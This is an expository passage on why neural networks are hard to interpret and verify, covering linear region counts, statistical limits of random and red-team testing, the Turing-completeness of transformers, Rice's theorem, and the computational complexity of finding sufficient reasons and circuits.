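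To test whether training finds more regions when they would be useful, Hanin and Rolnick trained the 96-unit network to memorise random yes-or-no labels for random points in the plane. The number of regions rose a little as the network memorised more points, but stayed within a small factor of its starting value until the task became too hard and training failed. Hanin and Rolnick suggest that a unit can switch many times only if its total changes very steeply or the weights line up very precisely, and that both arrangements are hard to reach by training.

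In *Expressivity Saturation*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of experiment with exact counts over a much longer training run. Their network also had three layers of 32 units, but they counted regions inside a square instead of the whole plane, so their starting numbers are lower.

| Randomly labelled points | Regions before training | Regions after 50,000 passes through the data |
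|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,151 | 2,436 |
| 500 | 1,151 | 4,229 |
| 1,000 | 1,153 | 3,152 |
| 2,000 | 1,154 | 1,925 |
| 5,000 | 1,151 | 621 |
| 10,000 | 1,152 | 41 |

More points make the task more complex, but beyond 500 points the number of regions falls. With 10,000 points, the network failed to separate the labels at all. Its 41 regions would be much easier to list than the 4,229 of the network with 500 points, but having fewer regions does not make it a better network.

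Another experiment by Qi and colleagues shows how far training can fall short of what the weights allow. They trained three-layer networks to reproduce functions of one input with a known number of straight pieces. Based on the upper limit on regions, two units might be enough for a function with four pieces, but the smallest network to succeed in every run had 108. For 24 pieces, no network succeeded, even the largest, which had 192 units.

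The region counts estimated in *The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025) are also far below the theoretical limits. For layers of 128 units, going from two layers to four raised the estimated number of regions from about 4,400 to 7,060, while the upper limit rose from 6.6 × 10⁷ to 4.4 × 10¹⁵. In *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization*, Milkert, Hyde and Laine (2023) forced networks to have more regions by restricting their weights, so that a network with d layers starts with 2ᵈ regions and keeps them during training. On convex functions of one input (those whose graphs curve upwards throughout), the resulting approximations were several orders of magnitude more accurate than those from ordinary random starting weights.

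"Surprisingly few" means few relative to the maximum, and the exact counts above come from networks with two or three inputs. Each image in MNIST, a standard test collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. A single hidden layer of 96 units with random weights divides the space of such images into 2⁹⁶ regions, or about 8 × 10²⁸, which is also too many to list.

Many language models have no exact linear regions, because they use smooth functions in place of ReLU and multiply activations together. *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the smooth functions with small ReLU networks. These only have to be accurate where real text occurs, since natural language fills just part of the space of possible inputs. The replacement creates regions to study, but they describe an approximation to the model that is faithful only on the chosen data.

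### What random tests can establish

Nobody can check every prompt, but a tester can draw prompts at random. If the model fails on a fraction p of the prompts that the tester's method produces, then n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This probability is about 5% when p is 3/n, and lower when p is larger. So if all n tests pass, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

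Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who were claiming complication rates of zero. It works for n above about 30 and does not depend on the number of possible inputs. Three thousand tests without a failure put the rate below one in a thousand whether there are a million possible prompts or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, so we can estimate how often a network fails even when its behaviour is highly varied.

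Very low failure rates are much harder to establish by testing. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that getting no harmful answers from 520 test prompts puts the rate below 0.57%, and getting none from 2,100 puts it below 0.14%. At a rate of 0.14%, a model would still give 1.4 million harmful answers in a billion queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, report that developers usually test on hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day. Putting the rate below one in a billion would take about three billion tests without a failure.

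A random sample can easily miss an exception. Someone could add three ReLU units to the tent network to put a narrow bump on one of its 1,048,576 pieces. The one-sentence rule would then be wrong on that piece, but there would be only a 0.2% chance that any of 2,100 random inputs landed there. Passing all 2,100 tests would be good evidence that the rule is right on more than 99.8% of inputs, but it would not prove that the rule is always right.

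The rule of three also applies only to inputs that come from the same source as the tests. If some kind of prompt were almost absent from the tests but very common in use, no number of clean tests would limit the failure rate in use. Kaur compared two public collections of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On a scale of text similarity, the test prompts scored 0.18 or 0.19 with one another but less than 0.06 with the real queries. These queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how closely the tests resemble real attacks. An attacker who wants the password from the first section would search for a prompt that works, and testing a random sample does not limit how likely that search is to succeed.

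Tests also provide less information when they resemble one another. Test writers often produce many prompts by rewording a few. If m is the average number of versions of each prompt and ρ is the correlation between their results, a standard correction divides the number of prompts, n, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 25 versions and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 2,100 prompts provide about as much information as 620 unrelated ones. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) makes a similar point about developers' published results. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task, and an Anthropic result was a count of tasks on which the model had 30 attempts each, so neither number can be used in the formula as a count of independent tests.

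With extra assumptions, one can go beyond 3/n. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and Jones and colleagues make use of this. A query that has never produced a particular harmful answer may still have a one-in-a-million chance of producing it, and they can often compute that probability without waiting for the answer to occur. They then look at how the highest probability grows as they examine more queries.

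Jones and colleagues base their forecast on the assumption that −log(−log p), where p is the highest probability among n queries, grows linearly with log n. For example, suppose the highest probability is 10⁻⁸ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent has halved, so under this assumption it will halve again with each further tenfold increase, giving 10⁻² among 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹ among 100,000. In practice, they fit the line to the ten queries with the highest probabilities.

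When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, their forecast for harmful chemical and biological information was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Over all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but 900 tests and the rule of three alone would give no useful information about such rare answers. They still have to assume that the test queries and the real ones come from the same distribution, and their simulated attackers did not adapt their queries to the model's replies.

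## What changes when the same weights are used again and again

A language model runs one forward pass for each token it writes, so a 500-token answer takes 500 passes through the same weights. Each pass after the first takes in text that earlier passes produced. Recurrent networks, an older design, have this kind of feedback built in, because their activations at one step are part of their input at the next.

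A single pass can do only a limited number of sequential operations because the network has a fixed number of layers. *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* (Fortnow, 2026) puts the number at about a hundred for the largest current models. The loop removes this limit because the model can put a partial result into the context, use it in the next pass, and continue for as long as someone lets it run.

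### Column addition

School addition also repeats one fixed rule. To add 478 and 256, we start with the right-hand column. 8 + 6 is 14, so we write 4 and carry 1. Then 7 + 5 + 1 is 13, so we write 3 and carry 1. Then 4 + 2 + 1 is 7, and the answer is 734. Each column has only 200 possible cases (ten digits times ten digits times two possible carries, 0 or 1), but repeating the rule lets us add numbers of any length.

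The explanation of why this works is also short. After k columns, the digits written so far plus 10ᵏ times the carry equal the sum of the last k digits of the two numbers. After two columns of the example, this is 34 + 100 = 134, which is 78 + 56. If the equality holds after k columns, the rule for one column makes it hold after k + 1, so it holds for numbers of every length. This proof by induction guarantees the result for infinitely many sums without testing any of them.

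So a loop with unlimited behaviour can have a complete interpretation in the strict sense. But if a trained network uses a rule like this one, someone still has to find it in the weights.

### How the number of steps matters

A person can track the order of five cups through a long list of swaps by writing down the new order after each one. Theorists widely conjecture that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, cannot track the cups in a single pass for lists of every length. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that it can if it produces intermediate tokens, called a chain of thought, in proportion to the length of the list.

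*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how a transformer's abilities grow with the number of intermediate tokens. In the table, n is the input length. The statements about what transformers cannot do depend on standard but unproven conjectures.

| Intermediate tokens | What transformers can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that very shallow circuits can solve, which excludes tracking the cups |
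| About log n | Slightly more at most, but not whether a route exists between two points on a map of one-way streets |
| About n | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of states can compute, including the order of the cups |
| A fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that ordinary programs can solve in a time that is a fixed power of n |

These results are about what some setting of the weights could do, and training may not find that setting. The positive results also need a slightly modified transformer whose numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the run's length, just enough to number the positions in the context. Numbering a million positions takes 20 bits, more than a 16-bit number has, and any fixed precision is too low for a long enough run.

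### Fixed weights as a universal computer

A Turing machine has a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape. At each step, it reads one symbol on the tape, and the table determines which symbol replaces it, which way the machine moves and which state it enters. A universal Turing machine can run any computer program written on its tape. A class of systems is Turing-complete if it can compute everything Turing machines can.

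Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, proved that recurrent networks are Turing-complete, and that 1,058 units are enough for a universal one. An earlier section described storing a dataset in the digits of a weight. Siegelmann and Sontag instead keep the weights fixed and store the Turing machine's tape in the digits of two activations, one for the part to the left of the machine's position and one for the part to the right. Each part is a stack of bits, written as a base-4 number in which the digit 1 stands for 0 and the digit 3 stands for 1.

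For example, a stack with the bits 1, 0, 1 from the top down is stored as 0.313 in base 4, or 0.859375 in decimal. To read the top bit, the network multiplies the number by 4 and subtracts 2, which gives 1.4375. Its units replace anything above 1 with 1 and anything below 0 with 0, so 1.4375 becomes 1. To remove the top bit, the network multiplies the original number by 4 and subtracts 3, which leaves 0.4375, or 0.13 in base 4. Reading the top bit again gives −0.25, which becomes 0.

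Each stored bit takes up two binary digits, so a tape that can grow without limit requires activations with unlimited precision. An activation with sixteen binary digits would hold a stack of only eight bits.

A transformer can record the computation in its context instead. Pérez and colleagues proved in 2021 that transformers are Turing-complete if their precision can grow with the logarithm of the length of the run, according to *Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024). That proof uses a different transformer for each task, but Qiu and colleagues constructed a single transformer that can compute every computable function, given the right prompt. The prompt is a program of simple instructions, such as moving left on a tape, writing a 1, or jumping to another instruction if the current cell contains 0. The transformer carries out the instructions one by one and records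 its steps as tokens. Qiu and colleagues' proof assumes exact arithmetic, and the number of digits still has to grow as the run gets longer.

A complete account of this transformer's weights would explain how it carries out instructions but not what a particular program does, just as a manual for a computer's processor does not explain the word processor running on it.

Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, removed the need for growing precision. Their transformer treats its context window, the text it can take into account, as a queue. It reads the oldest token and adds a new one at the end, so the contents of the simulated Turing machine's tape keep circulating. The number of weights and their precision stay fixed, while the window has to grow and the formula that encodes distances between tokens has to change with it. How long the window must be depends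 on how much memory the computation uses, not on how long it runs, so the window can be much shorter for problems that need little memory but many steps.

### An existing model, and what a fixed window allows

In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) translated a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols into 2,027 rules that act on a string of symbols. Each rule matches the first two symbols, adds one or two symbols to the end, and removes the first symbol. The string grows only through the 16 rules that add two symbols. Schuurmans and colleagues put all the rules into a prompt for an existing model, Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001, made it always choose the most probable token, and checked that it gave the right output for each rule. Applying the rules repeatedly can carry out any computation, provided the string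 can grow.

A lookup table with 2,027 entries could replace the model in this experiment. The string is outside the model, and a small program moves along it, showing the model two symbols at a time. The proof covers only 2,027 contexts, and checking them requires no knowledge of how the model finds the right rule. The result therefore gives no reason to think the model is hard to explain, although other evidence might.

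Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object that most of the proofs for transformers are about a family of models rather than a single model. If longer inputs need a longer window or more precision, each length needs a different model. A model in use has a fixed window and fixed precision, so what it can compute depends on how the surrounding software handles text that no longer fits in the window.

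Coding assistants such as Claude Code can replace older parts of the context with a short summary. Cui and colleagues prove that a system that does only this needs a fixed amount of memory, however long the input is. It therefore can't do a task as simple as checking whether z = x + y for binary numbers of every length if x, y and z come one after another. The system needs all the digits of x when y arrives, and a summary of limited length can't hold them if x is long enough. In column addition, the digits arrive in pairs, so only the carry has to be remembered.

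The same kind of fixed transformer can do more if the software adds each new token to the end of the whole remaining text and moves the window along. The system can then compute anything a Turing machine can compute with memory proportional to the length of the input.

### Rice's theorem

Turing-completeness matters for interpretability because of a theorem Henry Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers properties that depend only on what a program computes, not on how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

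*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the standard proof, which relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose someone had an algorithm that could decide whether a program prints a certain password on any input. To find out whether a program M stops on an input w, they could write a new program that silently runs M on w and then prints the password. The new program prints the password if and only if M stops, so the algorithm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

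*Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) proves the same theorem for recurrent networks whose activations can be any fractions. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, use Rice's theorem to argue that no procedure can check whether an arbitrary AI model's outputs always meet a given standard. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) applies the theorem to agents that interact with their surroundings, on the grounds that a program can simulate the interaction. That is not enough, because Rice's theorem applies only if the class of agents is as rich as the class of all programs. A program can also simulate any machine with a fixed number of states, yet algorithms can decide many questions about all such machines.

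The theorem also allows proofs about particular programs. For example, the proof by induction still works for an addition program in a Turing-complete language. Melo and colleagues therefore recommend building AI systems from operations that engineers have already proved to be aligned, and making sure that the systems always stop. This requires a property that still holds when the operations are combined. Two operations that each print half of a password may be harmless separately but reveal the whole password together.

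Rice's theorem matters even to someone who wants to explain just one network if that network is universal, because its prompts are then programs. With unlimited memory, no algorithm could decide for every prompt whether the network would ever print the password. It would be easier to refute a guarantee that no prompt leads to the password, because one of the possible programs prints it.

Even so, a universal machine can have a complete interpretation in the strict sense. The machine with 15 states and two symbols has a table of only 30 entries. A person can follow the table, and it correctly gives every step on every input. Nothing about the machine's workings is hidden, but its computational power means that no general method can predict whether it will stop. Rice's theorem rules out a general method for prediction and for guarantees, but a short account of the mechanism is still possible.

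### Finitely many states

Rice's theorem does not apply to a network with fixed precision and a fixed window, because such a network has only finitely many states. Siegelmann and Sontag point out that no algorithm can decide for all their networks whether a given unit ever outputs exactly 0, but that if the units can output only 0 or 1, an algorithm can decide this by running the network until a state repeats. However, 1,058 such units have 2¹⁰⁵⁸ states, or about 3 × 10³¹⁸, so the run could be far too long to finish.

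The same is true of the last section's language model with 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts, if it always chooses the most probable token and its context is only the last 1,000 tokens. Some context must eventually repeat, and from then on the output repeats too. To find out whether the model ever prints the password, someone could run two copies, one twice as fast as the other, and wait until both have the same context again. By then the faster copy has produced everything the model will ever produce. This takes very little memory, but at a billion tokens per second it could take more than 10⁴⁹⁸³ years.

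If the software draws tokens at random, almost any text could appear eventually, because softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, apart from rounding. We then have to ask how probable the password is rather than whether it can appear.

Every precise question about such a model has an answer, but the obvious way of finding it is useless. A better way may exist for a particular network, as it does for addition.

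### Memory outside the model

Many systems let a language model save notes or files and read them later. According to Cui and colleagues, a fixed transformer that can read and write memory can be as powerful as a Turing machine. If the memory can grow without limit, the number of states is no longer finite and the halting problem applies again. Actual storage is finite, but a one-terabyte disk has 2 to the power of 8 × 10¹² possible states, so checking them all is just as infeasible.

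In practice, outside memory also means that the weights and the prompt no longer determine the output. If someone edits a file that the model reads, the same prompt may lead to a different answer. An account of the weights would still correctly describe how the model gets from a context to its probabilities. But to predict what the whole system does, one would also need to know what is in the files, which may include text from other people and programs.

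Cui and colleagues note that if the surrounding software can run programs in a language such as Python, the whole system is Turing-complete regardless of the network. The system's computational power is therefore not evidence about the network. Schuurmans and colleagues similarly criticize an earlier result with outside memory (Schuurmans, 2023), in which ordinary text-processing programs did some of the computation.

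Outside tools can make a system easier to explain. Fortnow mentions that neural networks are bad at multiplying large numbers but can write code to do it. A person can read that code and see why the product is right, whereas the network's own multiplication would be hard to trace through its activations. Explaining why the network wrote that code still requires understanding its weights.

### Logical depth and irreducible computation

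Some answers can be found only through a very long computation. In the 1980s, the physicist Charles Bennett introduced a measure called *logical depth*, which is roughly the time a computer needs to produce an object from its shortest description. (His exact definition also allows slightly longer descriptions.) Kolmogorov complexity measures only the length of the shortest description.

A million zeros have little depth, because a short program prints them quickly. A million coin flips also have little depth, since their shortest description is usually the sequence itself and copying it is quick. A table of perfect Go moves is probably very deep, because the short program that tries every continuation would take an enormous amount of time to produce it.

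Bennett also showed that a fast process is very unlikely to turn a shallow object into a deep one. Training takes a great deal of computation, so the weights it produces may be deep. Even if they are, fully explaining the network need not take as much computation as training it, because depth measures the work needed to produce the weights from a short description, and anyone explaining the network already has the weights. Similarly, checking a proof can take far less time than finding it.

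Stephen Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if no method can work out its state after n steps with much less computation than carrying out the steps. The tent network in the last section is reducible because a single formula gives the result of all twenty repetitions.

Wolfram's best-known examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of black and white cells, where each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Under rule 30, a cell becomes black if exactly one of two conditions holds: its left neighbour is black, or at least one of the other two cells is black. Starting from one black cell, the rule produces a pattern whose central column looks random. Wolfram believes that rule 30 is irreducible, but nobody has proved it.

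The time hierarchy theorem implies that no general shortcut exists for universal machines. It states that some problems can be solved in a given time but not in much less. A method that could quickly predict the result of every program would solve these problems faster than the theorem allows. This is a worst-case result, and many individual programs do have shortcuts.

In his 2024 essay *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Wolfram argues that trained systems use irreducible computation. He trained very simple systems, including some based on cellular automata, by making random changes and keeping those that did not make the results worse. The systems learned their tasks, but often in complicated ways that he could not explain simply. He compares training to building a wall from irregular stones instead of bricks, because it can use any behaviour that happens to fit. He therefore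 expects that trained networks will usually have no simple explanation, and that requiring one would make them less capable.

The essay gives suggestive examples but does not prove that large networks work this way. A process can also be irreducible and still have a short explanation. Rule 30 can be stated in one sentence that holds for every cell, even if finding the colour of a cell in the millionth row requires computing the rows before it. Irreducibility matters little for a single forward pass, because running the network already gives the result quickly, but it matters more when the loop runs for a long time.

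### Predicting what matters

Often nobody needs to predict every step. In *Computational Irreducibility and the Predictability of Complex Physical Systems* (2004), the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed that simpler laws can hold for large-scale features of a cellular automaton. They used a method called coarse-graining, in which they grouped cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single cell, and looked for a rule that the new cells obey exactly. It worked for some automata in each of Wolfram's four classes, which range from the simplest to the most complex, and for at least one automaton that is universal.

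Rule 146 is an example that can be checked by hand. Under this rule, a black cell stays black only if both its neighbours are black, and a white cell becomes black only if exactly one of its neighbours is. The patterns can look irregular. But if we divide the row into blocks of three cells and look only at every third step, a block will be all black at the next look exactly when it and the blocks on both sides are all black now. This is because three adjacent black cells can only come from five one step earlier, those five from seven, and those seven from nine.

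So full blocks never appear in new places, and every run of them loses one block at each end between looks. A run of 21 full blocks with non-full blocks on both sides will be gone after 11 looks, or 33 steps. We can know this without computing the 33 steps. But the simpler rule leaves out almost everything else about the pattern, and it doesn't help predict the colour of a particular cell.

For a language model, the corresponding difference is between predicting every token and predicting some property of the result, such as whether a program it writes will pass its tests. Israeli and Goldenfeld's work shows that we can't conclude that trained networks have no simple large-scale laws just because their individual steps are irreducible. They did not study trained networks, however, and these may still have no such laws.

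We can also treat detail that is too complex to follow as random. Fortnow illustrates this with a cryptographic pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a short secret key into a long string of bits that no efficient program can distinguish from coin flips. The key determines every bit. Fortnow proves that a learned model of limited size must be almost indistinguishable from coin flips if it describes the generator's strings at least as well as coin flips do and its probabilities never get too small. Such a model can't predict the next bit, but it correctly gives 0 and 1 a probability of about one half each.

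People could treat a network's outputs in a similar way, as with the random tests in the last section. This is only an analogy, since Fortnow's theorem is about how networks model the world, not how people explain networks. The analogy also fails when what matters is a small detail, such as a single prompt that reveals the password.

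## How hard it is to compute an explanation

Checking every possibility can take hopelessly long even for a single forward pass. A network with 300 yes-or-no inputs has 2³⁰⁰ possible inputs, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and nobody can run it on all of them. But someone who has the weights can also analyze the network algebraically, as in the earlier example where a few lines of algebra described what the nine-number network does on infinitely many inputs.

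Computational complexity theory studies how fast the best possible method can answer a given kind of question. A method counts as fast if it takes *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the problem's size, n. For a problem of size 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

### Finding, refuting and counting

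Suppose a hospital has 300 nurses. A network has one input for each nurse, which records whether that nurse works tonight, and it outputs 1 if the roster meets all of the hospital's rules. Does any roster meet them all? Finding one may take a long search, but anyone who has one can use a single forward pass to prove that the answer is yes. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that is quick to check.

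For questions in the class *coNP*, every "no" answer has such a proof. One example is whether the network outputs 0 for every roster, because a single roster with output 1 proves that the answer is "no". Similarly, a single context that makes a language model likely to print the password disproves the guarantee that no context does.

Counting the rosters that meet the rules is a problem in the class *#P*, which contains the counting versions of NP questions. Counting them is at least as hard as finding out whether any exist, because once we have the count we can check whether it is zero.

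The hospital might also ask whether it can choose 20 nurses so that the roster meets the rules no matter which of the others turn up. Naming the right 20 doesn't give a quick proof, because checking that they work is itself a coNP question. Questions of the form "is there a choice that works in every case?" make up the class Σ₂ᵖ, on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

A question is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time method for it would give polynomial-time methods for everything in NP. It is *NP-complete* if it is also in NP, and "complete" has the corresponding meaning for the other classes. Most theorists believe that no NP-hard question has a polynomial-time method, but this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP, is unproven. The hardness results below all depend on it or on similar conjectures.

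The first roster question, whether a given network ever outputs 1, is NP-complete because ReLU units can compute logical operations. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) gives two such units. For inputs of 0 or 1, max(1 − x, 0) computes "not x" and max(x₁ + x₂ − 1, 0) computes "x₁ and x₂". These two are enough to build any logical formula, and the resulting network is not much larger than the formula. A fast method for answering the roster question would therefore also solve *satisfiability* (SAT), the standard NP-complete problem, which asks whether some choice of true and false makes a formula true.

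### Sufficient reasons

Barceló and colleagues give the example of a journal that uses software to accept or reject papers. The software rejects one paper because it has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points, and it would reject any paper with those two features. This explanation is a *sufficient reason*, a set of input values that fixes the output regardless of the other values.

A majority vote of three bits is small enough to check by hand. On the input 1, 1, 0, the output is 1. The first two values are a sufficient reason, because two votes out of three make a majority. The first value alone is not sufficient, and neither are the first and third together, because 1, 0, 0 gives 0. So the smallest sufficient reason has two values. On the input 1, 1, 1, any two of the three values are a sufficient reason.

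We can ask other questions about the same vote. On 1, 1, 0, changing either 1 to 0 changes the output, while on 1, 1, 1 it takes two changes. If we know only that the first value is 1, three of the four ways of filling in the other two give a majority of 1s.

Trying every possibility becomes infeasible as the number of inputs grows. With 100 inputs, there are about 10²⁸ sets of 40 values that might be a sufficient reason. Each set leaves 60 values free, so checking it by brute force takes about 10¹⁸ forward passes.

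A majority vote is an example of a *perceptron*, a single unit that outputs 1 if the weighted total of its inputs reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose a perceptron has weights 4, 3, 2 and 1 and a threshold of 6, and all four inputs are 1. The two largest weights add up to 7, so the output stays at 1 even if the other two inputs become 0. No single weight reaches 6, so the smallest sufficient reason, the smallest set of input values that guarantees the output, has two values. The same method works for any perceptron. It ranks the inputs by how much they contribute to the output, then keeps just enough of the top ones to guarantee that output whatever values the rest take. A multilayer network has no such ranking in general, because the effect of one input can depend on the others.

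### Comparing kinds of model

Barceló and colleagues asked whether the common belief that some models are more interpretable than others has a counterpart in complexity theory. They compared perceptrons and multilayer ReLU networks with decision diagrams, of which decision trees are the best-known example. Decision diagrams are flowcharts that test one input value at a time and never test the same value twice on the same path. All the models' inputs and outputs are 0 or 1.

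| Question | Decision diagram | Perceptron | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k values change the output? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Is this set of values a sufficient reason? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k values? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the missing values give 1? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

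Multilayer networks are never easier to explain than the other two, and usually harder. In the last row, they are as hard as perceptrons, but the count for a perceptron can be approximated quickly to within any chosen percentage. For a multilayer network, even an approximate count would have to distinguish zero from a positive number, which would solve SAT.

The hardness results for multilayer networks hold even with a small, fixed number of layers. Barceló and colleagues also found some evidence that explanations are harder to compute for deeper networks. If a further conjecture is true and the weights have few digits, finding the smallest change to the input that alters the output is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6.

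A decision tree is about as easy to read as a model can be, and anyone can get a sufficient reason from one by following the path that an input takes and noting the values along the way. Yet finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard. So NP-hardness doesn't mean that people can't understand a model, and Barceló and colleagues do not claim that complexity is the right definition of interpretability.

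### Finding the smallest circuit

A sufficient reason is a set of input values, so it doesn't describe what happens inside the network. Many interpretability researchers look instead for circuits, the parts of a network that carry out an identifiable piece of its computation. In the complexity results, a circuit is any set of units and the connections between them. It is *sufficient* for an input if removing all the other units doesn't change the network's output for that input.

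*Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) proves that finding the smallest sufficient circuit is NP-hard, whether the circuit has to work for one input or for all inputs. One of its proofs starts from the *clique* problem, which is NP-complete. An example of this problem is deciding, given a list of people and who is friends with whom, whether there is a group of k people who are all friends with one another.

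The proof turns the list into a four-layer network with one input unit, one unit for each person, one for each friendship, and one output unit. Suppose a friendship unit becomes active only if the units for both friends are in the circuit, and the output unit needs k(k − 1)/2 active friendship units, which is six for k = 4. A circuit of 12 units that includes the input, the output and six friendships can include only four people, and four people can have six friendships only if they are all friends. So the network has a sufficient circuit of 12 units exactly when the list has a group of four mutual friends.

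This network has a single input, so if that input is 0 or 1, a two-row table describes everything the network does. The difficulty therefore comes from asking for the smallest set of parts, not from varied behaviour.

Some NP-complete problems become manageable when a particular quantity is small, so the problem might be easier for a small circuit or a shallow network. Suppose a museum wants to place guards at junctions so that every corridor has a guard at one end or the other. With k guards, the search takes about 2ᵏ steps times the size of the floor plan, so ten guards multiply the work by about a thousand, however large the museum is. Theorists believe the clique problem has no method like this. Trying every group of ten among a thousand people means checking about 2.6 × 10²³ groups.

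The smallest-circuit problem resembles the clique problem in this respect. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, show that it stays hard when the depth, the size of the circuit, the numbers of inputs and outputs, and the sizes of the weights and biases are all small. The friendship network shows why. It always has four layers, and the size of the circuit depends only on k, so a method that was fast for small circuits would be fast for small groups of friends. The 2025 paper also classifies other questions that researchers ask about circuits:

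| Question | For one input or a given set | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit with at most k units? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can removing at most k units change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Can copying the activations of at most k units from another run reproduce that run's output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Is there a set of at most k units that overlaps every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
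| Does the output survive the removal of any k units from a given group? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |

The first four also resist approximation. Suppose a fast method could always find a sufficient circuit with at most five units more than necessary. We could then join six copies of a network so that any circuit for the whole must contain a circuit for each copy. The total excess is at most five units, so the circuit for at least one copy has no excess, which solves the original problem exactly. A different argument rules out fast methods that can get within any chosen percentage of the smallest size. Adolfi and colleagues also rule out several kinds of method that are only usually right or only usually fast. The theorems leave open whether some fast method could always find a circuit at most twice as large as the smallest.

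### Weaker questions with fast answers

It is much easier to find a sufficient circuit and one unit whose removal would break it. Adolfi and colleagues call such a circuit *quasi-minimal*. Suppose we remove the network's units one by one, in any order. The whole network gives the right output and (we may assume) the empty one does not, so at some point removing a single unit must break the circuit. We can find such a point by binary search. We first remove the first half of the units and test the rest. If the output is still right, we search later in the order, and otherwise earlier. Each test halves the range, so a million units take only about 20 tests.

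The circuit may be almost as large as the network, and we know of only one unit in it that matters. A stricter method keeps trying to remove single units until every remaining one is necessary. This also takes polynomial time, but a million units could require 500 billion tests, which would take 16 years at a thousand tests per second.

Even then, the circuit may be larger than necessary. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example in which a network combines its parts' outputs by exclusive or. One part outputs x₂, and two others both output x₁ and so cancel each other. Removing only one of the two changes the result because the other is no longer cancelled, but removing both does not. A method that tests one part at a time never finds that both can be removed.

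Some other questions are easy too. We can find the units that are active on every dog picture in a collection, and on none of the other pictures, by running the network on each picture. If we suspect that 20 units back one another up, we can test every combination of removals in about a million runs for one input, however large the rest of the network is.

Adolfi and colleagues use these results to explain why circuits found in practice are often flawed. A well-known automated method from 2023 removes components one at a time when doing so barely changes the output. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the NP-hard versions of the problem, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. This would explain why these circuits often contain superfluous parts and can match the network on the test inputs but fail on others. The explanation is plausible, but a method can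 also fail for reasons unrelated to NP-hardness.

### Proofs about actual networks

Testing a circuit on a few inputs cannot show that it agrees with the network on the inputs in between. Hadad and colleagues instead use *formal verification*, in which a program tries to prove that no input in a given region leads to a forbidden output. Formal verification is NP-hard for ReLU networks and conditions made of linear formulas.

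The nine-number network shows how a verifier can work. Suppose we want to prove that its output is never above 1 when both inputs are between 0 and 1. The sum of the inputs is between 0 and 2, so h₁ is between 0 and 2 and h₂ is between 0 and 1. Since the output is h₁ − 2h₂, it can't exceed 2. This bound is correct but too loose, because it combines the largest h₁ with the smallest h₂, which never occur together. The verifier therefore splits the problem into two cases. If h₂ is inactive, the sum of the inputs is at most 1, and so is the output. If h₂ is active, the sum is at least 1, so the output, which is 2 minus the sum, is again at most 1.

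Each such split can double the number of cases, so 50 undecided units could produce 2⁵⁰ cases. Good verifiers avoid most splits by computing tighter bounds.

To verify a circuit, Hadad and colleagues run it alongside the whole network on the same input and use the verifier to try to prove that the two outputs stay close. They start with the whole network and remove one part at a time, keeping each removal only if the proof succeeds. Some of the parts are filters, small sets of weights that a network applies at every position in an image. Every circuit has to work for three images and for all small changes to them. The table compares these circuits with ones found by the same procedure using tests on the three images instead of proofs.

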